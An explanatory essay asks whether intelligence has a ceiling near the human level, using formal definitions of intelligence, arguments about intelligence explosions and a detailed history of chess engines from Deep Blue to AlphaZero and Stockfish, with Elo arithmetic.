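# Does Intelligence Have a Ceiling Near the Human Level? The Evidence from Chess, Human Groups and History

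## What a ceiling near the human level would mean

Researchers in artificial intelligence and philosophers of mind disagree about how far intelligence can exceed the human level. Some think humans span a short range low on a long scale, and that machines could go far beyond it. Others think human thought is already close to the best any mind can do, or close to the point where more intelligence stops being useful, and that machines would level off near the human level.

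If intelligence has a ceiling near the human level, advanced AI would amount to a very large supply of capable workers that are cheap, fast and easy to copy, but unable to find anything that the best human experts could not also find. If the ceiling is much higher, machines could solve problems that no person or institution ever would. The difference also affects how people should prepare. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2017) points out that systems able to grow powerful before anyone can react call for a very different approach from systems that improve over decades and never get much past the human level. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) add that if progress continues beyond human-level AI, society may face a series of upheavals rather than just one.

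There is no agreed way to measure the intelligence of every possible mind, so people argue from particular cases. They point to programs that beat every human at chess, groups that outperform their individual members, and how much more people can do now than their ancestors could with much the same brains. Each case may be evidence about one kind of ceiling but not another.

### Three kinds of ceiling

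A ceiling on minds is a level of intelligence that no mind, or no mind of a given kind, can exceed. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program, however well designed, can work out for every possible program whether it will eventually stop running.

A task ceiling is the best result anyone, however intelligent, could get on a task. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds whether the player is a child or a superintelligence.

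A method ceiling is the highest level of ability that one way of building AI can reach. For instance, a system that learns only from written text may never pick up skills that people do not put into words.

Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the task ceiling. The coin game has none, since any attentive adult soon finds the best policy, but this is not evidence of a ceiling on minds. A slowdown in today's language models would not be evidence of one either, because they could have reached the limit of their method while a different method kept improving.

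In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a longer list of limits on the growth of AI systems that help to build their own successors. His outermost limit is that of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game if its opponent started with a big enough advantage, and might find chaotic systems impossible to predict. This limit combines a ceiling on minds with several ceilings on tasks. Ord places the limit on intelligence per unit of resource below it. A mind that needed a galaxy's energy would take a long time to arrive, because our solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars.

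The other limits on Ord's list are method ceilings. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best algorithm for the same computing power. Training data lack information about many domains. Progress may also stall before it reaches any of these limits, because of some limitation in the AI that began it. Ord objects that people who discuss runaway AI progress sometimes assume it would end only at the limits of intelligence itself, when it might end well below them. If progress did plateau, we could not tell from the plateau alone which limit had caused it.

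### A score for intelligence, and its maximum

We need a definition of intelligence to say that one mind has more of it than another. Legg and Hutter define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, based on what most of the definitions they collected from psychologists had in common. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game, an exam or a laboratory. The definition applies to both brains and programs because it depends on the results an agent achieves, however the agent works inside.

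Legg and Hutter then turned the definition into a number:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- $\mu$ is an environment: a rule that takes the same history and gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe next and what reward it will get. Rewards are numbers, and they stand for the goal.
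- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. It lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

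The agent faces every computable environment, and its result in each has the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. Some such weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to follow, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

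The score favours breadth. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it only plays chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off and usually repeats the best one. So a machine can be far superhuman at one game and still rank near the bottom of this scale. Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for handling signals from human sense organs, and they thought some learning algorithms might score nearly as well.

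No agent can score above 1, because no environment gives a total reward of more than 1 and the weights of all the environments add up to at most 1. AIXI, which Hutter had defined in earlier work, has the highest score of any agent. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation it updates those probabilities, then takes the action with the highest expected future reward across all the environments. This maximizes the score because the score is itself an expected reward over the same environments with the same weights.

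AIXI can still lose in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out banknotes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. A sensible player learns to say yes and take the money, not knowing that saying yes in the thirteenth round will get him shot. A player who isn't intelligent enough to see the pattern may say no and survive.

Nobody can build AIXI. Calculating $K(\mu)$ requires finding the shortest program that gives a certain output, which means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those keep running, and no general procedure can determine whether they will ever stop. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this incomputability as one of the definition's major limitations. Programs can approximate AIXI from below, with approximations that improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing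 power for steady gains.

So under this definition a ceiling on minds exists, and every mind that anyone could build lies beneath it. The theory gives no figure for how far beneath it humans are. The score is also not a good way to compare people with machines. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), a mathematical paper on ranking agents, objects that environments of 100 bits or less determine almost all of the score, although almost all environments are more complex than that, and that the score depends on the choice of reference computer. Legg and Hutter had argued that changing the computer adds at most a constant to $K$, and that the constant is small for any reasonable choice. But even a small constant can change an environment's weight greatly, since 20 bits is a factor of about a million.

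### The argument for a long way up

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case that machines could leave people far behind. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an intelligence explosion. His reasoning takes it for granted that there is somewhere higher to go. Later writers supplied reasons to think so, which fit together like this:

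1. Evolution did not search for the highest possible intelligence. It produced a species just able to start a civilisation, and civilisation followed before evolution could go much further.
2. Biology limits brains for reasons that have nothing to do with thinking. A skull holds only so much tissue, a body can feed only so much of it, and nerve signals are slow.
3. Machines need not have these limits.
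4. A mind without these limits could be much more intelligent than a human.
5. Therefore human intelligence covers a small part of the possible range, and machines could go far beyond it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the argument, gave the premise about evolution its best-known form. He wrote that humans are probably the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" and fill that niche because they got there first (quoted on organism.earth). A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion opened by the user DragonGod, argued from the timing: people had essentially the same mental capacities 20,000 years ago as today, and hominids only slightly less intelligent lived for millions of years without building a civilisation.

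If this argument is right, humans are at the bottom of the range of minds that can found a civilisation, but it does not show how far up that range extends. If the range were narrow, the first species to enter it would also be close to the top.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers tried to close that gap. He restated Good's reasoning as a formal argument that runs from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any human, then to AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument could fail, he noted, if humans are already at or near an upper limit of intelligence. He replied that it would be surprising if evolution happened to have reached such a limit recently. Physics and the theory of computation do impose limits, he added, but there is little reason to think that human cognition is close to them.

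Human intelligence might instead be at a local peak, where every small change makes it worse even though some very different designs would be better. Chalmers thought this unlikely to stop progress, because minds can vary in very many ways and a designer can move straight to a distant design without building the ones in between. These are judgements of plausibility, and he said he had no knockdown argument against such obstacles.

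Diminishing returns was the obstacle of this kind that he took most seriously. Suppose that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence allows a further gain of only 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting level, however many generations followed. That would be a ceiling near the human level, but only for that process of improvement, and a better process might pass it.

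The fourth premise, which people seldom state, is the weakest. Machines could be bigger and faster than brains without it being true. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so he does not count a mind as more intelligent if it is only faster.

### Brains, chips and the limits of physics

Computer hardware is much faster than neurons. According to Shortform's summary of Bostrom's book, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second, while electronic signals travel at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second. Electronic signals are therefore 2.5 million times as fast as nerve signals. An ordinary processor runs at least two billion cycles a second, ten million times a neuron's maximum firing rate.

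Physics allows far more computation than current chips achieve. Genewein and colleagues list the main limits. Nothing carries information faster than light. Bremermann's limit is the maximum speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound is the maximum information that a finite space with finite energy can hold. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, and it is the easiest limit to compare with the brain. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so the roughly 20 watts a brain uses could power about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. The brain has on the order of 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions at which neurons pass signals to one another. If each passes on about one signal a second, the brain's total is tens of millions of times smaller than the number of erasures the limit would allow. The comparison is crude, since one synaptic signal may be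 equivalent to many bits, but the gap is wide enough to support Chalmers's view that human processing is nowhere near the physical limits.

Comparing the speed of one neuron with that of one processor exaggerates the machine's advantage, because billions of neurons work at once. Counting operations also ignores how efficiently they are used. Genewein and colleagues observe that simply giving a brute-force search more computing power fails on virtually every problem beyond toy examples, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently. Chalmers likewise expected software to be a bigger bottleneck than hardware. A fast mind would also have to wait for the results of experiments on living organisms or economies, unless someone could simulate those systems accurately enough.

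Slow communication may even have helped people. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, who argues that humans have to form deep internal models of the world and of each other because they can communicate so little per second. A machine that takes in data at high speed might never develop such models because it might never need them.

### Faster, more numerous or better

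Bostrom calls an intellect superintelligent if it greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Sotala reports that Bostrom distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, explains that collectives do best on work that divides into parts, and that adding members or organising them better improves a collective. It describes quality superintelligence as the ability to do intellectual tasks that humans cannot in practice do at all.

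A ceiling on the quality of intelligence alone would still allow gains from speed and from the number of minds. Even if no mind could be cleverer than the cleverest human, a machine that matched that human and ran a thousand times faster would do a century of human thinking in about five weeks, and its owners could run a million copies of it.

Genewein and colleagues think that AI will probably not level off around the human level, or at least that groups and organisations of AIs will not, because AI has advantages that grow with computing power. An AI can take in and put out information faster than a person, think faster, and hold more in working memory. It can also move to better hardware. People can copy it along with everything it has learned, and the copies can share their experience directly. Genewein and colleagues therefore reserve the term "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms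 tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

Because of the qualification about collectives, a large population of AIs, none of them cleverer than a person, could satisfy the claim by outperforming every human organisation, even if individual minds had a ceiling at the human level. The judgement also comes from people who build these systems, including Legg and Hutter. It rests on theory and general properties of digital computers, not on any measurement of where a ceiling lies. The same report acknowledges that the current way of building AI may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

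### A limit is not a limit near humans

Some writers argue that the ceiling comes from the environment, which is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to bring much benefit beyond a certain point. Sotala finds this argument in Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016). Looking further ahead means evaluating vastly more possibilities, and many kinds of prediction also require exponentially more measurements. Weather forecasters, for example, have few observations compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary, and small errors at the start grow until the forecast is useless.

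Sotala accepts that these limits to prediction are real, but replies that they do not imply humans are particularly close to them. Even if no one could ever forecast the weather beyond some fixed number of days, human forecasters might be reaching nine tenths of that span or one tenth, and we would have to measure to find out which. The same caution applies to the optimists, because a physical limit tens of millions of times beyond the brain does not show that any particular task has much room for improvement.

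Other objections do not depend on unpredictability. One is that chess is a misleading example, because most real tasks leave little room to do better than a skilled human. DragonGod defends universality, the claim that humans can in principle understand anything that can be understood, so a machine might be quicker but never different in kind. According to Genewein and colleagues, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology" whose effects would be no larger than the internet's and would come slowly enough for societies to adapt.

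### Measuring superiority: the Elo scale

In games, at least, there is an established way to measure how much better one player is than another. The Elo scale gives each player a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, then A's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Take a player rated 2,800 against one rated 2,600. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10 to that power is about 0.32, so $E$ is 1/1.32, or about 0.76. Over 100 games the stronger player should collect about 76 points, perhaps from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99.

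Researchers use Elo ratings for game programs such as AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, but the ratings are easy to misread. Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength, which is defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies strength by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year is therefore improving linearly in rating but exponentially in strength, and Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better. A curve that flattens on one scale may still rise steeply on the other, so flattening alone is poor evidence that a ceiling is near.

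Elo ratings are also relative. Adding 500 points to every player's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. Ratings can show that a program is superhuman, and by how much, but perfect play has no fixed rating, so a program's rating alone does not show how far it is from the task ceiling.

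## How chess programs passed the best human players

The first programs to enter human chess tournaments played like ordinary club members. Mac Hack, which programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology entered in 1967, earned a rating of around 1,500. In 1983 Belle, a machine from Bell Labs, became the first computer to earn the US master title, which requires a rating of 2,200. Five years later Deep Thought reached about 2,550, a typical grandmaster's rating, and beat Bent Larsen, once one of the world's best players.

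The world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat Deep Thought 2–0 in 1989 and its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, 4–2 in 1996. In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue won a rematch 3½–2½ against Kasparov, who was then rated about 2,800. Six games are too few to show which player was stronger, and IBM never let the machine play another match, but later results left no doubt that programs had passed the best human players. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a program running on an ordinary computer, beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2. A program first passed 2,900 in June 2006 on a Swedish rating list that had been calibrated in 2000 with games against people. By September 2008 the top program on the list was rated 3,238.

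### How the older programs chose a move

A chess program, or engine, has to judge positions and look ahead. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, a free engine, did both when it won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish scored a position by adding up weighted features that people had chosen, such as the value of the pieces, how freely they could move and how safe the king was. Its developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

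Stockfish searched ahead on the assumption that each side would play its best move, and worked backwards from the scores at the end of each line of play. A technique called alpha-beta pruning let it skip lines that could not change which move it chose. Suppose it has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move would let the opponent win its queen for nothing. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because the move is already worse than the first. Deep Blue had much the same design.

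These engines were superhuman, but they contained a great deal of human chess knowledge, so a sceptic could say that they applied what grandmasters already knew, faster and without lapses of attention. That is much harder to say of AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in December 2017, because DeepMind gave it no chess knowledge beyond the rules.

### AlphaZero's network and its search

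AlphaZero replaces the list of features with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, or parameters, change during training:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_{\theta}(s)$$

Here $s$ is the position and $\theta$ the parameters. The network's first output, $\mathbf{p}$, is a probability for each possible move, in effect a guess at which moves are worth examining. It covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probability of every illegal one to zero. The second output, $v$, is an estimate of how the game will end, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The input is a stack of 119 grids the size of a chessboard, which record where the pieces are now, where they were over the previous seven moves, and details such as the right to castle.

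On its own the network would play by instinct. AlphaZero adds a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations through many short simulations. Each simulation has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in the tree, choosing among them by a selection rule, until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
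2. The network evaluates that position and supplies $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$.
3. The program goes back along the path, adds one to the visit count of each move on it, and includes $v$ in each move's average value, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

The selection rule favours moves that have a high average value, that the network thought likely, and that the search has seldom tried. AlphaZero took it over from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier program for the board game Go. In symbols, the program picks the move $a$ with the largest value of

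$$Q(s,a) + k \, P(s,a) \, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

- $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the simulations that have gone through move $a$.
- $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the network gave the move.
- $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, and the sum under the square root counts the visits to all the moves in that position.
- $k$ sets how much the search explores.

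Suppose a position has three possible moves and 100 visits so far, and $k$ is 1. The search has tried move A 79 times, with an average value of 0.10 and a network probability of 0.6, so its total is 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/80, or 0.175. Move B has 19 visits, an average of 0.05 and a probability of 0.3, so its total is 0.05 + 0.3 × 10/20, or 0.20. Move C has two visits, an average of −0.30 and a probability of 0.1, so its total is about 0.03. The next simulation therefore goes to B, although A has the higher average. If B's average is unchanged after five more visits, A will have the highest total again. Over many simulations, the search visits a move more and more if it turns out better than expected, and spends very few visits on hopeless moves.

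When the simulations end, AlphaZero plays the move they visited most often. During training, it instead picks each move at random, with probability proportional to the move's visits, so that its games are more varied.

According to Silver and colleagues, averaging the values suits a neural network because a network sometimes misjudges a position badly. Alpha-beta search looks for the best line and can carry the worst of these errors to the final decision, whereas errors tend to cancel out in an average over thousands of positions.

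### Learning from its own games

AlphaZero begins with random parameters, so its first games are close to random play. It plays both sides and runs 800 simulations before every move. When a game ends, the rules give the result $z$: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Each position from the game then becomes a training example containing the search's visit proportions, written $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the final result. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this quantity, the loss function:

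$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

The first term penalises bad forecasts of the result. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the penalty is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those from the search. Suppose a position has two legal moves, to which the network gave probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the search gave them 0.7 and 0.3. The second term is then about 0.95, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.61 if the network matched the search. The third term keeps the parameters from growing too large.

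The network improves because the search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone. Training teaches the network to predict what the search found, without running the 800 simulations the search needed. The next search starts from better predictions and evaluations, so it finds better moves, which become the new training targets. The rules of chess, not the network's evaluations, determine the result of every game, and this keeps the program from just confirming its own mistakes.

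Silver and colleagues mention an earlier program, Meep, that also learned from self-play and beat international masters in 13 games out of 15. But Meep evaluated positions using features people had designed, and it searched with the alpha-beta method and the extensions programmers had added over the years.

AlphaZero's chess training took about nine hours and 44 million games, and it passed Stockfish's rating after four hours. Training was this fast because DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 of its specialised chips, called TPUs. A single chip would have needed about five years. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years to play that many games. So AlphaZero became superhuman with far more practice than any person could get, and its results do not show that it learned more from each game than a person does.

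### The matches against Stockfish

The 2017 preprint reported a 100-game match against Stockfish in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Chess programmers and players soon objected to the conditions. Each side had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time on easy moves for use on hard ones, as its designers had intended. It had no opening book, the table of prepared first moves that engines often use, and only one gigabyte of memory for positions it had already analysed. The version was also a year old. One reader of a blog post about the match thought the conditions so unfair that he put AlphaZero's true rating at about 2,780, below that of the best humans.

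A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported a 1,000-game match with normal tournament time limits. Stockfish ran on as many processor cores as it had in the championship.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
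| Stockfish's hardware | 64 processor threads | 44 processor cores |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57% |
| Rating lead this implies | about 100 | about 50 |

AlphaZero's lead was smaller under fairer conditions, which suggests that the critics were partly right, but it still won 155 games and lost six. It also won matches by a large margin against a newer development version of Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening book. The objection that the programs ran on different hardware cannot be fully answered, because Stockfish could not use TPUs and AlphaZero depended on them. Each program ran on the kind of hardware its makers had designed it for, and nobody can say exactly what an equal match would have been.

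AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It made up for its slower search by being better at selecting which positions to examine.

The same algorithm also beat the leading programs in Go and in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play the other two. AlphaZero is a general method for learning board games, but each program it produces is about as narrow as Deep Blue.

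Engines built on human knowledge still had room to improve in 2017. Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, still judged positions by features that people had written, yet its developers rated it 150 points above the version that had lost to AlphaZero. That is more than AlphaZero's lead in either match, though ratings from different conditions are not exactly comparable. Later that year Stockfish 12 added a small neural network that runs fast enough for an alpha-beta search. Doggers reported the resulting gain in strength in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. In 2017 Silver and colleagues had observed that alpha-beta engines with neural networks had never been able to compete with engines that used faster, handwritten evaluations. Stockfish 12 overcame that apparent limit less than three years later.

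The two traditions have since merged. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, uses a network trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 44 points over the previous version.

### How far ahead the programs are

Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, had a rating of 2,804 in December 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Suppose that he played a long match against a program 750 points stronger. By the Elo formula his expected score per game is

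$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{750/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 75} \approx 0.013$$

That is 1.3 per cent, or 1.3 points from 100 games. He might get it with two or three draws and no wins.

The actual gap is hard to measure. CCRL, a group of volunteers who test engines, rated Stockfish at about 3,650 on its standard list in November 2026, about 850 points above Carlsen. Pohl (2026), who runs another well-known list, rates Stockfish 19 at 3,905, which is 1,100 points above Carlsen. Carlsen would score about three quarters of a point per 100 games if the gap were 850 points, and one draw in roughly 280 games if it were 1,100.

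None of these figures comes from games between Carlsen and the engines. Elo ratings are relative, so they are only meaningful among players connected by games, and the best humans and the best engines have played almost no serious games against each other for many years. Pohl says engines no longer have human or "realistic" Elo numbers, and calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo. He set Stockfish 19 at 3,905 and rated every other engine relative to it.

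Ratings also differ between engine lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4,093 points on one list and 3,829 on another. Both lists use shuffled starting positions, but they differ in which positions they allow and which engines they include. Pohl also starts his games from openings he selected to prevent draws, which spreads the engines' ratings further apart than ordinary chess would.

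A more basic problem with the 1.3 per cent is that the formula has mostly been tested on players within a few hundred points of each other. Applying it across 750 points assumes that margins add up as the formula requires along a long chain of opponents, so that A's results against B and B's against C predict A's results against C. A grandmaster who wanted only a draw and avoided complications might do better than the formula predicts, or he might do worse because engines do not get tired during a long game.

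The Stockfish developers made an estimate that does not depend on comparing two rating lists. They thought that version 11, running on four modern cores, would be an even match for the human champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's time, or about a fifth of a second for every three minutes the champion took. This is also an estimate rather than a match result, and later versions are stronger. It suggests that the gap is too large for uncertainty about its size to cast much doubt on whether it exists.

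At the speed that Silver and colleagues recorded for Stockfish, four cores would examine about a million positions in a fifth of a second, far more than a person examines in a whole game. Much of the engines' superiority therefore comes from speed, which Chalmers would not count as greater intelligence. Speed explains less of AlphaZero's superiority because its search is selective, but it is still part of the explanation, since AlphaZero examines 60,000 positions a second.

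### What each doubling of computation buys

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, drew a lesson from chess that goes against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Writing in January 2018 for Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, he plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from the 1980s onwards and found that they rose in an almost straight line for more than 30 years. Over the same period, computing power doubled about every 18 months and the algorithms improved at a similar exponential rate. Exponential growth in computing power and algorithmic quality had therefore produced only linear growth in playing strength.

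Felten put the historical gain at about 50 points a year, which works out at 75 points for each doubling of computing power. This attributes the whole gain to hardware. If better algorithms contributed as much as better hardware, the programs had the equivalent of a doubling every nine months, and each added about 38 points. The developers of Stockfish 17, a recent program, say it reaches roughly the same quality of play as version 14 at least six times as fast. Version 14 came out about three years earlier, so software improvements alone were equivalent to doubling computing power every 15 months or so.

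The rating gain from doubling thinking time varies between programs. In the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. Silver and colleagues also point out that strong players draw so many games that rating differences at the top of chess shrink. A doubling that makes a program noticeably better may therefore add few rating points.

Felten then asked what would happen to Good's intelligence explosion if designing intelligent machines were like chess. If a machine's skill as a designer, and so the speed at which intelligence grows, rose only with the logarithm of its intelligence, then intelligence at time $T$ would be roughly proportional to $T \log T$, which grows barely faster than a straight line. Intelligence would increase by a factor of about 2.3 between time 100 and time 200, compared with about 1,000 if it doubled every ten units of time. Felten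 did not claim to know that machine design works like chess, but he found it very plausible. He thought that those who predict an explosion should have to show why it does not.

Some readers replied that Felten's straight line depended on his choice of scale. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten agreed that the programs' strength had grown exponentially by Ord's measure, which he called ExpElo. He still considered Elo the natural measure, because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone argued about AI and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 Elo points wide. A reader, Sami Liedes, answered that chess results only rank players, so every numerical scale is arbitrary and the shape of its curve is no evidence of a general trend.

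Chess officials chose the Elo scale because it is convenient for ranking people, and that choice has no bearing on how quickly machines could improve other machines. However, the relation between computation and results does not depend on the scale. If doubling the computation adds 75 points, it multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.5, and a hundredfold increase multiplies them by about 18. Measured by those odds, the returns clearly diminish, and the argument about Good's intelligence explosion depends on whether returns in machine design are similar. Genewein and colleagues leave that open for AI in general, writing that continued exponential growth in computation could bring linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or anything in between.

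Felten's graph is evidence against a ceiling near the human level, despite the conclusion he drew from it. Diminishing returns did not stop the programs anywhere near the level of the best humans. At 75 points per doubling, a lead of 750 points takes ten doublings, or 15 years at the historical rate. The line was still straight as it passed Kasparov's level, whereas progress should have slowed before then if the best human play had been close to a natural limit. The upper part of the line relies on games between engines, which brings in the problems of separate rating pools, but the programs also beat Kasparov and Kramnik themselves. Felten expected the line to flatten within a few years because he thought the programs were approaching perfect play, but that would be a task ceiling some way above the human level.

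### Chess as a closed world

The most common objection to drawing larger conclusions from chess is that hardly anything else resembles it. In chess and Go, nothing happens by chance, both players can see the whole board, each turn offers a definite list of moves, and it is obvious who has won. Readers of the Princeton CITP post argued about this objection. One thought that running a country, an economy or a McDonald's was basically a matter of game theory, so machines would eventually beat people at those tasks too. Another replied that the ability to win board games does not carry over to management or picking stocks.

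AlphaZero's algorithm depends heavily on those features. Silver and colleagues state that the program has perfect knowledge of the rules, and it uses them throughout. The rules give it the exact position that follows from any sequence of moves, so its search never mispredicts the effect of a move. They also supply the result at the end of each game, which is the only part of the loss function that does not come from the program itself. Because the program needs only the rules to play, it could play 44 million games without waiting for anything in the outside world.

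Self-play would not help much with developing a drug or choosing an education policy, because neither task has an exact simulator to play in. No program can calculate exactly what a new molecule will do in a human body, and a clinical trial takes years, so a company could not run a thousand of them, let alone 44 million. Most experts would accept a trial's result, but people can still disagree decades later about whether an education policy worked.

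This objection seriously weakens the argument that because self-play took a program from random moves to superhuman chess in a few hours, it could do the same for any skill. It does less to weaken the idea that machines could surpass people at open-ended tasks. Medicine lacks the quick, exact practice that chess allows. Without it, self-play may hit a method ceiling, perhaps well below the best doctors, but a different method could still do better. The rules of chess have no bearing on how much room there is above the best doctors, which depends on the task ceiling in medicine. Some tasks outside games share part of what makes chess easy to practise. For example, a computer can check a formal mathematical proof without a human judge.

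Chess shows that the best human level is not a barrier in itself. Hundreds of millions of people have played the game, and some of the most gifted have studied it full-time since childhood, with centuries of written theory to build on. If talent, effort and accumulated knowledge could bring people close to the best possible result in any difficult intellectual task, they would probably have done so in chess. Yet programs far surpassed the best players, first with human knowledge and then without it. So when the best experts in a field stop improving, or all perform at about the same level, that is not good evidence that they are near its limit.

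Extending the chess result to general intelligence requires two further premises. Many other tasks must have as much room for improvement above the human level as chess, and some method must be able to reach that level of performance without an exact simulator. Deep Blue and AlphaZero support neither premise, because they have only played board games.

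## How close chess programs are to perfect play, and what skill cannot overcome

In the simplest games, ordinary people already play as well as anyone could. Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions, so players soon learn everything worth knowing about it, and two careful players always draw. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *When do brains beat brawn in chess* observes that you could draw even against AIXI, the ideal agent of Legg and Hutter's theory.

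Checkers, or draughts, has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that it is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and their program has a strategy that never loses with either colour. They worked backwards from the final positions to calculate the correct result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. Then they searched forwards from the start until they reached positions they had already solved. The forward search covered only roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or one in five million, because a proof that White can hold a draw has to cover every move Black might make but needs only one good reply to each.

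Schaeffer and colleagues call this a weak solution. It gives a safe strategy from the starting position, whereas a strong solution gives the correct result for every position that can arise. *Othello is Solved* (2023) presents a weak solution for Othello, also using alpha-beta search.

Marion Tinsley, the best human checkers player, was probably close to playing perfectly. He lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, and in 1992 he narrowly beat Chinook, the program that led to the proof. His human opponents must have missed some of his mistakes, so his losses undercount them. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any person, but the room for improvement over the best human play seems to have been small.

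### Working backwards from checkmate

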